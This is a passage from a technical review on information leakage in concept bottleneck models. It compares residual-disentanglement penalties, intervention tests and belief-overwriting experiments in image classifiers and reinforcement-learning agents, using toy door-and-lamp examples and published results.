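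A blunter test is to retrain the model on shuffled concept labels, so that they no longer match the pictures, and see whether it can still do the task. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test and also compares predicted concepts with true ones. The model it proposes showed no sign of leakage, while an existing model that passes continuous concept values to its final stage leaked strongly.

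These measures can't be applied unchanged to beliefs under partial observability. In the original door problem, without the guard, let $y$ be the best action given the lamp. A perfect belief variable, which is either 0.73 or 0.22, determines $y$ completely, while the true state of the lock removes only 19% of the uncertainty about $y$. The concepts-task leakage is therefore 0.81, even though the variable contains only the correct posterior. Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives 0.56, out of a maximum of 0.69. Both measures count the agent's legitimate uncertainty as leakage. This matters less in image classification, where the image usually determines the concept.

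The ideal posterior $b^*$ would be a fairer reference for a belief variable $b$, giving the measure $I(y; b \mid b^*)$. This measure is zero for the ideal head and 0.38 for the head that encodes the guard. Calculating it requires the belief state, so it is practical mainly in small simulators.

### The evidence from trained policies

Almost all of these results come from classifiers, mostly of images. The closest thing to a measurement in reinforcement learning is in an appendix to Grupen's dissertation, where Grupen replaced all of the agents' concept estimates with the true values at every step. If the agents had been encoding extra information in their estimates, this would have removed it and reward should have fallen sharply, but it fell only slightly. Grupen concludes that there may be some leakage but that the estimates reliably encode the true concepts.

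That is reasonable if the estimates were already nearly perfect, but if they were uncertain, the true values should have helped. In the guard example, a policy without leakage goes from 0.3 to 3.0 when it receives the true state of the lock. The policy with leakage goes from 1.8 to 0, because it treats a value of 1 as a sign of the guard and walks up to every locked door. A policy between the two could show almost no change. Parisini and colleagues make a related point about classifiers: a bad result on this test shows leakage, but a good result doesn't rule it out.

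### Remedies and their costs

Rounding is the simplest remedy, since 0.73 and 0.75 both become 1. Some policies have it built in. Raman and colleagues define theirs on concepts that are either 0 or 1, and Ye and colleagues' action network receives only the most probable value. But rounding also removes the legitimate uncertainty, which reduced reward from 3.72 to 3.48 in the flickering-lamp example.

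Rounding may not even be enough when there are many variables. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by cutting the space of digit pictures in two at random, then tried to predict parity from which side of each cut a picture was on:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, yes-or-no values | Accuracy, predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

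A hundred arbitrary yes-or-no facts about a picture describe it fairly well, whatever their names are.

Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty while still rounding. They ran the concept network many times with random units switched off, rounded each answer, and averaged these votes. In the parity test, accuracy stayed at 50%. In another test, where uncertainty about the concept was itself a clue to the answer, the votes gave 95% accuracy, compared with 52% for ordinary rounding. This would probably not work for the lamp. If each run outputs something near 0.73, every vote is "locked" and the average is 1. The votes reflect uncertainty in the network's calculation, but here the uncertainty comes from the lamp.

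Almudévar and colleagues penalize extra information in the variable directly, by adding a term that makes each variable predictable from its true label. For a yes-or-no concept, the term is the squared distance from the variable's value, before it is converted to a probability, to a target of +3 for true or −3 for false. When the lamp is lit, the average target is about 1.4 with or without the guard, so the penalty discourages encoding the guard in the head's output but still allows that output to reflect uncertainty about the lock.

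At its strongest setting, this penalty removed all measurable leakage in the robot-arm pictures, and accuracy on the task fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On birds, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. In a third set of everyday photographs, the penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lost accuracy as a defect, because that accuracy had depended on facts outside the list. The guard policy would similarly drop from 1.8 to 0.3.

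The remaining option, which Margeloiu and colleagues favor, is to train the two stages independently, with the second stage learning from true concept values. An action network trained this way never encounters 0.75 and can't learn to treat it as a signal. But it never encounters 0.43 either. It has no reason to put its threshold at 0.4, where the payoffs require it, and might try the door when the detour is better. (Training the belief head first and then the action network on its outputs avoids this problem, but it is the arrangement that leaked in the parity experiment.)

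### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to use it. On this view, the model needs the extra information, and the useful question is where it goes.

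Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part $\bar C_i$ that changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$ that doesn't. The remainders together, $R$, should supply what the true concepts $C$ leave out about the target $Y$, given the input $X$:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

The other condition is that what concept $i$ contributes to the prediction should be found in $\bar C_i$. To encourage both, he adds a loss that measures the model's error on the task after every concept has its true value:

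$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_y\bigl(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\bigr)\bigr].$$

This trains the final stage $f$ to use the correct concepts along with whatever else the encoder $g$ provides. He conjectures that the second condition follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and reusing the supplied concepts is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

His main test used bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model with independently trained stages and no such units. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well. They also relied on similar concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same in both models. Two versions of the model without extra units, trained from different random starting points,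 shared 4.5. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

He also argues that critics rarely define "interpretable" precisely enough to test whether leakage reduces it. Even a model without leakage can't fully explain its decisions if its list is incomplete, and a partial explanation is still useful. He concedes that leakage can make corrections ineffective in badly trained models, and that it may cause trouble when conditions change or when models learn misleading shortcuts.

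The argument for using unlisted facts is convincing, since a policy that ignores the guard earns 0.3 when it could earn 1.8. But the bird experiment gave the extra information 500 units of its own, so it supports using a residual more than it supports a lock variable that moves when a guard appears. If the residual holds the information about the guard, the lock variable reads 0.73 whether the agent takes the detour or tries the door, and a reader can tell that something else made the difference. Putting that information in the lock variable instead gives readings of 0.73 in one case and 0.75 in the other, and the reader may wrongly conclude that this change explains the agent's choice.

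## Can the policy act without using its named beliefs?

A residual can carry information about things the lock variable leaves out, such as the guard. But it receives the same observations as the belief head, so it can also carry the state of the lock. One of the two door policies compared earlier copied the lamp into its residual and gave its accurate lock variable no weight. When a residual repeats information that the belief variables are meant to carry, researchers call it concept-residual leakage.

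### Why designers add a residual anyway

A short list of beliefs costs reward, and a designer rarely knows in advance whether the list is long enough. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured what a residual is worth in image classifiers that identify 200 species of birds or 50 kinds of animals. They trained the models with the full list of named concepts and with a small part of it:

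| Task | Named concepts | Accuracy, no residual | Accuracy, 20-unit residual | Accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 71.3% | 71.8% | 68.6% |
| Birds | 22 | 49.0% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| Animals | 85 | 91.9% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Animals | 9 | 68.4% | 91.8% | 92.5% |

With the full lists the residual hardly mattered. With the short ones it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

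A residual can also help when no concept is missing. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that a simple final stage may be unable to combine the concepts it receives. Suppose a door opens only if exactly one of two switches is on. An action network that just adds up weighted beliefs can't compute this from a belief about each switch, but a residual can compute it and pass the result to the network.

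Debot and Marra tested this on a task where the model adds two handwritten digits and the named concepts are the digits. Models with a linear final stage were accurate only if they relied on the residual, and very inaccurate otherwise. Models with a flexible final stage could have added the digits from the concepts alone, but they still used the residual when trained only for accuracy.

### Three ways to separate the residual from the beliefs

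Later in 2023, most of the team behind the locked-door policy studied the problem in image classifiers. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared a plain residual with three ways of separating it from the concepts. Two of them appeared earlier: whitening, which removes correlations among all the concept and residual units, and the mutual-information penalty, which discourages dependence of any kind between the two vectors. The other is a penalty on cross-correlation. If the matrices $\mathbf{C}$ and $\mathbf{R}$ hold the concept and residual values for a batch of $n$ examples, it adds this term to the loss:

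$$L_{decorr} = \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{C}^{\top}\mathbf{R}\right)_{ij}^{2}.$$

Unlike whitening, this penalty doesn't touch correlations among the concepts, so two doors on the same lock cause no trouble.

In the door example, a residual unit that is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it isn't has a covariance of 0.125 with the lock variable. It adds 0.016 to the penalty, while a unit that encodes the flood adds nothing. But covariance depends on scale, so if the lamp unit took the values 0 and 0.1 instead, its penalty would be 100 times smaller, and the action network could compensate by making one weight ten times larger. Rescaling doesn't change mutual information, so a penalty based on it can't be reduced this way.

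The published formula also omits the entries where $i = j$, which compare each concept with the residual unit of the same number. Under this formula, a residual can copy each concept into its matching unit without penalty if the concepts are uncorrelated, though the code may well differ.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use a similar penalty, without that gap, in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its last layer receives the sum of three vectors: one built from named concepts, one built from unnamed concepts, and a remainder. The remainder is whatever the other two leave out, so when the model runs normally, the sum equals the vector that the last layer would have received with no concepts at all. Madsen and colleagues randomly switch off parts of the remainder during training so that the model relies on it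 less. They report that larger models separate named from unnamed concepts more cleanly and depend less on the remainder.

### Three tests

A correct answer doesn't show which route produced it, so Zabounidis and colleagues replaced parts of the final stage's input and measured accuracy again. They put in the correct concepts, then the concepts predicted for another randomly chosen picture, and then a random residual.

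The same tests separate the two policies for the door with the flooded detour. If each policy takes its more probable action, these are the average rewards:

| Test | Policy that uses its belief | Policy that copies the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Correct belief | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Random belief | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Random residual | 0.15 | −1.1 |

The policy that copies the lamp earns the same reward whatever its lock variable contains. Both policies need the residual for information about the flood, so their low rewards with a random residual are not in themselves a fault.

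Zabounidis and colleagues used four sets of pictures. The first is a set of bird photographs whose attribute labels they cleaned up by majority vote, giving an attribute to every picture of a species if more than half of that species' pictures had it. The cleaned attributes identify the species almost perfectly, so this list of concepts is complete. The second set has the same photographs with the original, noisier labels. The third, CIFAR-100, contains small photographs in 100 classes. Its concepts are 20 broader groups of five classes each, so knowing the group allows only 20% accuracy. The fourth is a set of 36,369 knee x-rays, with the arthritis grading task described earlier.

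During training, the final stage receives the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, and gradients from the task are blocked before they reach the concept layer. Any leakage therefore has to come through the residual. The final stage receives predicted concepts, which are sometimes wrong, only after training.

These are the average accuracies over three runs for the birds with cleaned labels:

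| Design | Nothing replaced | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Plain residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Cross-correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Ordinary accuracy ranges only from 75% to 79%, so it doesn't reveal when a model bypasses its named attributes. With a plain residual, giving the final stage another bird's attributes lowered accuracy by just four percentage points, so the model was identifying birds almost entirely without the named attributes it displayed.

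The mutual-information penalty reduced the leakage by far the most, but didn't eliminate it. With random concepts, the penalized model still identified 19% of the birds, compared with 2% for the model without a residual. A random residual cut the penalized model's accuracy from 76% to 44%, although the attributes alone would have been enough for the task.

Putting in correct concepts is not enough on its own to test whether a model uses its concepts. Doing so raised the plain residual's accuracy from 79% to 93%, presumably because correct concepts can decide between species that the residual leaves nearly tied, even if wrong concepts can't outweigh a residual that clearly favors one species. Whitening and the mutual-information penalty both reached 96% on this test, and only the test with random concepts revealed how much they differed.

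The x-ray results show why the random residual is also needed. With random concepts, the whitened model scored 38% and the model with the mutual-information penalty scored 40%, both very close to the 39% of the model without a residual. A random residual reduced the whitened model's accuracy from 71% to 56%, but the mutual-information model's only from 67% to 66%, which shows that the latter hardly used its residual. The mutual-information model was also slightly less accurate than the model without a residual, which scored 69%.

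### When the residual has a job to do

On CIFAR-100 the residual has to supply something the concepts lack, namely which of the five classes in a group the picture shows:

| Design | Nothing replaced | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Plain residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Cross-correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
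| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

Four models with the same accuracy had learned two different methods. The first three models with a residual used it to identify the class directly and made almost no use of the named group. The model with the mutual-information penalty combined the residual with the named group. Its accuracy was 11% with a random residual, exactly what the named groups achieve alone, and rose to 83% with correct groups.

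The penalty suits this task because the missing information can be independent of the concepts. A residual that encodes "the third class of the five" contains no information about the picture's group, and is useless without the group.

The size of the residual also mattered. Zabounidis and colleagues tried residuals of up to 64 units. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with correct concepts peaked at about two units for the plain residual and the cross-correlation penalty, then declined. With the mutual-information penalty, accuracy kept rising as the residual grew.

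The mutual-information penalty worked far less well on the birds with noisy labels. Random concepts reduced the plain residual model's accuracy from 76% to 74% and the penalized model's from 73% to 54%. The penalized model therefore still identified the species more than half the time when given another bird's attributes. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that the models don't use these concepts because they are too noisy to be useful, and that the penalty only does harm by making the final stage use bad concepts.

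That goes too far by their own standard, under which a list is useless if a model restricted to it does about as well as chance. The model without a residual got 47% of the birds right, and chance is 0.5%, so the noisy attributes are informative, though less so than the picture itself. Labels for a real robot's beliefs would probably resemble this noisy set more than the cleaned one, so the 54% may be a better guide than the 19% to the penalty's effect there.

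### When the estimate stops being an upper bound

Part of the remaining leakage may come from the way the penalty estimates mutual information. The estimate depends on a separate network, $q_\theta$, that learns to predict the residual from the beliefs. If $\hat I$ is the estimate and $I$ the true mutual information, the difference between them is

$$\hat I - I = D(\text{shuffled pairs} \,\|\, q_\theta) - D(\text{real pairs} \,\|\, q_\theta).$$

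$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $q_\theta$ describes the pairs perfectly and grows as the description gets worse. The estimate therefore falls below the true value when $q_\theta$ describes shuffled pairs better than real ones. Cheng and colleagues' guarantee of an upper bound does not cover this case.

The bound can fail even when the predictor isn't very bad. Suppose a yes-or-no belief is "yes" half the time and the residual matches it 90% of the time, so the true mutual information is 0.37. If $q_\theta$ has learned the correct match rate of 90%, the estimate is 0.88, which is above the true value. If it has learned a rate of 70%, the estimate is 0.34, which is already too low. At 60% the estimate is 0.16, and at 50% it is zero. The bound fails when the learned rate is below about 72%.

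The predictor can also fail because its form is too limited. The earlier residual is 0 when the lamp is unlit and +1 or −1 at random when it is lit. If $q_\theta$ describes this residual with a bell curve whose center can move but whose width is fixed, the best center is 0 in both cases. Its predictions then don't depend on the belief, so the penalty is zero even though the residual fully reveals whether the lamp is lit. A predictor with an adjustable width would detect this pattern but might miss others.

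Training can also lower the penalty without separating the residual from the beliefs. The penalty falls whenever the residual becomes harder for $q_\theta$ to predict, which can happen because the residual has lost information about the beliefs or because it encodes that information in a way $q_\theta$ misses. A low penalty at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of separation unless a fresh, more capable predictor also finds no such information.

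Zabounidis and colleagues re-estimated mutual information after training, with the same method, and checked how well it predicted a model's accuracy with correct concepts. On CIFAR-100, with residuals of 8 to 32 units, the estimate accounted for 79 to 88% of the variation between models, while cross-correlation accounted for at most 13%. But on the bird images with cleaned labels, cross-correlation was the better predictor at five of the seven residual sizes. They argue that replacing concepts and residuals is more reliable than either measure, partly because nobody knows how low the measures have to be.

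### Independent, and still able to correct the display

Even if the penalty worked perfectly and the residual were independent of the beliefs, the policy could still contain correct information about the lock where its lock variable is wrong. The following invented example shows how.

The door is locked half the time. The lock variable displays "locked" or "unlocked" and is wrong 20% of the time, at random. The residual encodes only whether the display is wrong:

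| Displayed belief | Residual | Actual state | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Display is right | Locked | 40% |
| Locked | Display is wrong | Unlocked | 10% |
| Unlocked | Display is right | Unlocked | 40% |
| Unlocked | Display is wrong | Locked | 10% |

The residual flags an error in 20% of episodes whichever belief is displayed, so the residual and the displayed belief are independent and their mutual information is zero. The residual is also independent of the lock, so a classifier trained to predict the lock from the residual alone would do no better than guessing. But the displayed belief and the residual together determine the lock exactly.

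In the original door problem, without the flood, a policy that used only the display would earn 4 on average. One that also uses this residual earns 6, as much as an agent that can see the lock. Using the residual therefore increases reward, and the penalty doesn't discourage it. In one episode out of ten, a person watching the display would see "locked" while the agent goes to the door and opens it.

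Replacing this policy's beliefs with random ones would cut its reward from 6 to 1. That drop would show that the policy uses the displayed value, but not that it uses the value as only half of a code. Correct beliefs would reveal the code, because they would lower the reward from 6 to 4. The residual would still flag an error in 20% of episodes, and the policy would then reverse a value that was now right.

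The residual can flag an error in the example only if the observation reveals whether the door is locked and the belief head has failed to learn this. The lamp doesn't reveal that. A head that outputs 0.73 for a lit lamp has already used all the evidence, so no residual can identify which of those doors are unlocked. But if the bolt is visible in the gap beside the door, and the head is too small to recognize it or learned from bad labels, such as GPT-4o's labels for the door in DoorKey, a residual trained on reward could learn to correct the head's mistakes. Real errors would rarely be as random as in the example, but a residual that flags only some of them would still be useful.

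The final stage in Zabounidis and colleagues' classifiers was trained on true concepts, so there were no errors for such a residual to help correct. Debot and Marra trained theirs on predicted concepts so that it would learn to handle mistakes. Oguntola and colleagues' action network also receives the head's own output. Training in both of these designs therefore rewards a residual that carries information about when the displayed predictions are wrong.

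Measuring how much information the residual adds about the actual lock, beyond the displayed belief, would detect this kind of correction. It would also detect the earlier case in which the head always outputs 0.5 and the residual carries the lamp. But it would miss an ordinary copy of the lamp, because a good belief already contains everything the lamp shows about the lock. Detecting both corrections and ordinary copies therefore requires both measures.

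### Penalizing use instead of overlap

Debot and Marra conclude more generally that separating the residual from the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for a prediction to depend on named concepts. Separation isn't sufficient because the residual can still drive the prediction with information unrelated to any concept, and it isn't necessary because the final stage might not use the residual.

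They propose measuring use directly with a Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same when the residual is replaced with a value that doesn't depend on the input. A corresponding penalty trains the model to make similar predictions with and without its residual. On photographs of celebrities, two linear models had almost the same accuracy, 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. But when judging whether a face was young, the penalized model gave much more of its weight to named attributes such as gray hair. A cruder remedy, randomly switching off the whole residual during training, improved the score only up to the point where further improvement would have reduced accuracy.

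The score doesn't always show what the residual is used for. In the flooded-detour problem, replacing the residual with its average changes the first policy's action only when the lamp is lit and the detour is flooded. It changes the lamp-copying policy's action only when the lamp is lit and the detour is dry. Each case makes up 27.5% of episodes, so both policies score 0.725, although one uses its belief and the other ignores it. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these uses either, and pushing the score to 1 would stop the policy from responding to the flood.

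Marcou and colleagues reject independence as a goal for another reason. If someone corrects a concept, they want the residual to change along with it, so that old information in the residual doesn't contradict the correction. Their model treats the scores behind the concepts and the residual as jointly normal variables. For one concept and one residual unit, correcting the concept's score by $\Delta$ shifts the expected residual score by

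$$\frac{\text{covariance of the two scores}}{\text{variance of the concept's score}} \times \Delta.$$

If the covariance between the belief and the residual is half the belief's variance, correcting the belief by 2 moves the residual by 1. The model estimates this covariance separately for each picture, and Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that two scores can rise and fall together across pictures while having almost no covariance within any one picture. This could be true of a belief and a residual that both follow the lamp, in which case correcting the belief would leave the residual's copy of the lamp unchanged.

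With 22 bird attributes and a residual of 500 units, correcting the attributes left the joint model's accuracy almost unchanged. When Marcou and colleagues added a loss like Espinosa Zarlenga's, which trains the final stage to predict well when every concept is set to its true value, corrections helped about as much with 500 units as with 20. With 20 units and every attribute corrected, accuracy exceeded 90%. A loss of this kind would also counteract the residual that flags errors, since that policy does worse when its beliefs are correct. But Debot and Marra caution that a model can respond well to corrections while its residual still carries much of the information it uses for the task.

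Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and it doesn't transfer directly to policies. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* builds concept bottlenecks for reinforcement learning, but it assumes that concepts are easy to perceive, which a hidden lock is not. Zabounidis and colleagues could train on true concepts because a picture usually shows whether a bird has a black wing. Under partial observability, an action network has to train on the head's uncertain output, and the residual can then increase reward by correcting whatever the head has failed to learn.

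## What happens when someone overwrites a belief?

The replacement tests in the previous section used image classifiers, which give one answer per picture. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects what the agent observes next. Changing the policy's lock variable from "locked" to "unlocked" can therefore affect the rest of the episode, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### One change over many steps

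The belief head computes its output as usual. An experimenter then replaces one value before it reaches the action network and leaves everything else unchanged, including the residual. In a simulator, the experimenter can copy the current state and compare the action probabilities with and without the replacement, so that nothing else differs.

The two cases differ after the first action. Suppose the door is five steps away, the lamp is lit, and the agent has started along the detour. If the experimenter changes the lock variable from 0.73 to 0.22 for a single step, the agent steps back toward the door. At the next step the head outputs 0.73 again and the agent turns around, so the change only adds two steps to its route.

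If the experimenter holds the variable at 0.22 instead, the agent walks to the door and tries it. When a locked door doesn't open, a good head with memory would output almost 1 and the agent would leave. But the overwritten variable stays at 0.22, so the agent may keep trying the door until the episode ends. The agent then loses reward partly because the belief is false and partly because it can't change.

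How an overwritten belief affects later steps also depends on where the agent's memory sits. In the tag-playing policies of Zabounidis and colleagues, the memory comes before the belief variables, so it never records the replacement value. Grupen's agents have no memory. In both designs, an overwritten belief affects later steps only through the agent's actions. An agent that receives its own earlier beliefs as input, like one version of Wen and colleagues' bread-heating robot, would also carry the false belief forward internally.

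Grupen measures the total effect as the reward lost over an episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(\bar s_t, \bar a_t)\Bigr].$$

The first sum is the reward of the untouched agent, and the second is the reward of the agent with the overwritten belief. The states have bars as well as the actions because the two agents are in different situations after the first changed action. A loss of reward shows that the belief mattered somewhere in the episode, but not where.

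### Correcting a robot's mistakes

Zabounidis and colleagues trained their defenders in simulation, then ran the policies on small wheeled robots without further training. At every time step, a program replaced any wrong belief with the true value. The "hard" policy had five kinds of belief and no residual. The "soft" one had only three, with a residual in place of the beliefs about opponents' positions and orientations. These are the shares of games the defenders won:

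| Game | Five beliefs, no residual | Same, corrected | Three beliefs and a residual | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 against 2 | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| Simulated, 3 against 3 | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Simulated, 5 against 5 | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

The only statistically significant gain was from 25% to 95%, or from 5 wins in 20 games to 19. The beliefs needed much more correction on the real robots than in simulation. The typical error in an opponent's direction was about 18 degrees in simulation and 107 degrees on the real robots, no better than guessing. The belief about which opponent to pursue was wrong 20% of the time in simulation and 92% of the time on the real robots. The action network was the same before and after the corrections, so the result shows that the fault was in the beliefs and that the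 network could act well on accurate ones.

Correcting only some of the beliefs gave less predictable results. With only position and orientation corrected, the real robots won 80% of their games. With everything corrected except the attackers' strategy, they won 60%. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that correcting the other beliefs made the strategy belief less accurate, presumably because the robots then moved into different situations. (If each figure comes from 20 games, the gap is only four games and could be chance.)

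A correction can also give the policy information it had no way of getting. With the flooded detour, replacing an accurate belief of 0.73 with the true state of the lock raises the average reward from 1.8 to 3.0. The gain from corrections therefore doesn't measure how inaccurate the beliefs were. This is a smaller concern for the robots, because their observations already included position and orientation, and correcting those two beliefs produced most of the gain.

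### When the residual disagrees

The policy with a residual went from two wins to none when Zabounidis and colleagues corrected three beliefs. They conjecture that the residual still carried uncorrectable errors caused by the move from simulation to real robots. That may be right, but the policy without a residual won only 20% of the time after the same corrections. Uncorrected information about position and orientation could explain both failures, whether or not the residual contradicted the corrections.

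The original door problem, with a dry detour, shows what a contradiction would look like. Consider three policies: one uses only its lock variable, another uses only a copy of the lamp in its residual, and a third averages the scores of the other two. With the lamp lit, these are their probabilities of trying the door:

| Policy | Variable left at 0.73 | Variable set to 0.22 | Variable set to 0 |
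|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the belief | 0.001 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |
| Uses only the residual | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Averages the two | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

When the experimenter sets the variable to 0.22, the belief has a considerable influence on the third policy's action probabilities, but the residual's copy of the lamp opposes it and the policy still takes the detour. If the experimenter records only the more probable action, the policy seems to ignore its belief. Image classifiers pose a similar problem. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to both corrected and corrupted values.

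Setting the variable to 0 changes the third policy's preferred action. But the head only outputs 0.73 or 0.22, so the action network has never received a 0. Its response to that value is an extrapolation, which in a real network with several layers could be almost anything.

### Does the action change in the right direction?

If overwriting a variable changes the agent's action, the variable has influence, but it doesn't necessarily mean what its name suggests. In the policy that encoded a guard in its lock variable, for example, setting the variable to 1, for "certainly locked", makes the agent try the door, which is the opposite of the effect its name would lead us to expect.

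A better test is to predict the new behavior from the variable's name. Zabounidis and colleagues did this in simulation by setting individual beliefs to chosen values. When they set the belief about the attackers' strategy to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side. When they set "in tagging range" to true, the defenders tagged far more often. When they gave both defenders the same opponent to pursue, the team won fewer games. Ye and colleagues report a similar test in DoorKey, where changing only the variable for whether the door is open changed the agent's behavior.

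These results are good evidence that the names fit, at least roughly. They don't show that the action network uses the beliefs only in that way, or that a belief contains nothing else.

### Using false beliefs to study a team

Grupen used overwriting to find out how agents work together. In a simulated kitchen, two agents whose policies have no residual fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. Grupen replaced everything each agent believed about its teammate and measured the reward over 100 episodes for each of five random seeds. The reward collapsed for a pair that had divided the work, with one agent bringing tomatoes and the other carrying dishes and soup. Another pair, which worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, lost no reward.

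Replacing an agent's beliefs about itself showed which agents contributed little. The team's reward fell sharply when both agents were productive, but didn't fall in a team where one agent never moved.

When Grupen replaced the beliefs about the teammate one at a time, only the belief about which direction the teammate was facing affected reward. To check whether this was because the replacement value was unfamiliar to the network, Grupen tried the head's average output for the direction the teammate faced most often, then moved that output to each of the other three directions. Reward fell in all four cases, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the effect.

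The combination of values could still have been unfamiliar, because a teammate that carries soup across the kitchen while always facing south would never have appeared in training. Holding the variable constant also removes whatever the agent learned from its changes, including any leaked information. Grupen's reassuring test for leakage, described earlier, used agents from a different game. When Grupen trained new cooks without a variable for direction, they came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup, so which variable matters may depend on which ones the designer provided.

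Another of Grupen's experiments shows how one agent's false belief can spread through the world. In a game called Clean Up, agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Replacing certain beliefs changed the rewards of agents 1 and 2 together, as if the two were cooperating. To find out why, Grupen recorded the outcomes for all the agents under every replacement, then used a regression to find replacements with similar outcomes:

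$$\min_{\beta}\ \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{X}_{\setminus i}\,\beta \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta \rVert_1.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds the outcomes of one replacement, and $\mathbf{X}_{\setminus i}$ holds those of all the others. The last term pushes most of the weights in $\beta$ to zero. The remaining weights linked agent 1's belief about the nearest pollution to its belief about the direction agent 4 was facing. Agent 4 cleaned the river, and agent 1 used both beliefs to judge when to run for the apples that appeared where agent 4 had been. Overwriting either belief made agent 1 move into agent 2's path and collide with it.

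Such a link means only that two replacements had similar consequences, so it suggests where to look. Grupen also had to watch the agents to discover the collision. The change in agent 2's reward doesn't show that agent 2 used any belief about agent 1.

### Concepts that nobody named in advance

Two studies from 2026 overwrote concepts that had emerged during training. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, started with an agent trained to play Go on a 7-by-7 board. A clustering algorithm sorted the agent's internal features into 64 groups, and a new policy learned to choose moves from the group number alone. In each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the group number with five alternatives in turn. The policy chose a different move in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials.

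This policy receives only the group number and always plays its top-rated legal move, so a single changed move would have proved that the number influences its play. The reported p-value, $8.6 \times 10^{-86}$, seems to compare 69.4% with 50%, which has no special significance here. The 69.4% figure is more useful as a measure of how often two groups lead to different moves. It doesn't show what any group means, and the groups have no names to test.

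The move stayed the same in the other 30.6% of trials, even though the group number was the policy's only information about the board. Two groups can lead to the same move, and some positions have few legal moves. In the door example, when the detour's reward is −5, the threshold for trying the door is 0.75, so changing the variable from 0.73 to 0.22 doesn't affect the action, even in a policy that uses its belief perfectly. Testing every value from 0 to 1 would reveal the switch at 0.75, though most of those values would not have occurred in the network's training.

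Pravetz also measured how much each group contributed to winning by disabling it, which meant playing a random legal move whenever that group came up. The most common group occurred in 33.0% of positions, and disabling it reduced the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Disabling another group, which occurred in 15.4% of positions, reduced the win rate to 51.8%. How often an agent uses a belief is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

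On the Atari game Breakout, the same method produced a policy that did no better than random play. Pravetz's explanation is that the right move depends on which way the ball is traveling, and groups based on still frames don't show the ball's direction.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, studied teams in the video game StarCraft. Each agent has 16 concept slots, and each slot mixes two vectors computed from the agent's history:

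$$\mathbf{c} = p\,\mathbf{c}^{+} + (1-p)\,\mathbf{c}^{-}.$$

The number $p$ is the probability that the concept is present. Sun and colleagues named 11 slots after training, according to which part of the observation each was most closely tied to. They then forced one slot's $p$ to 0 or 1 throughout a battle between three units and five enemies. The untouched policy won all its games, and each forced setting was tested in ten. These are some of the results:

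| Name given to the slot | Win rate with $p = 0$ | Win rate with $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent itself | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Direction of movement | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The win rate fell to between 0.00 and 0.70 for the four most affected slots, and ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 across all 11. A win rate of 0.90 is one loss in ten games, which is weak evidence of an effect, but a fall from ten wins to none is much stronger evidence.

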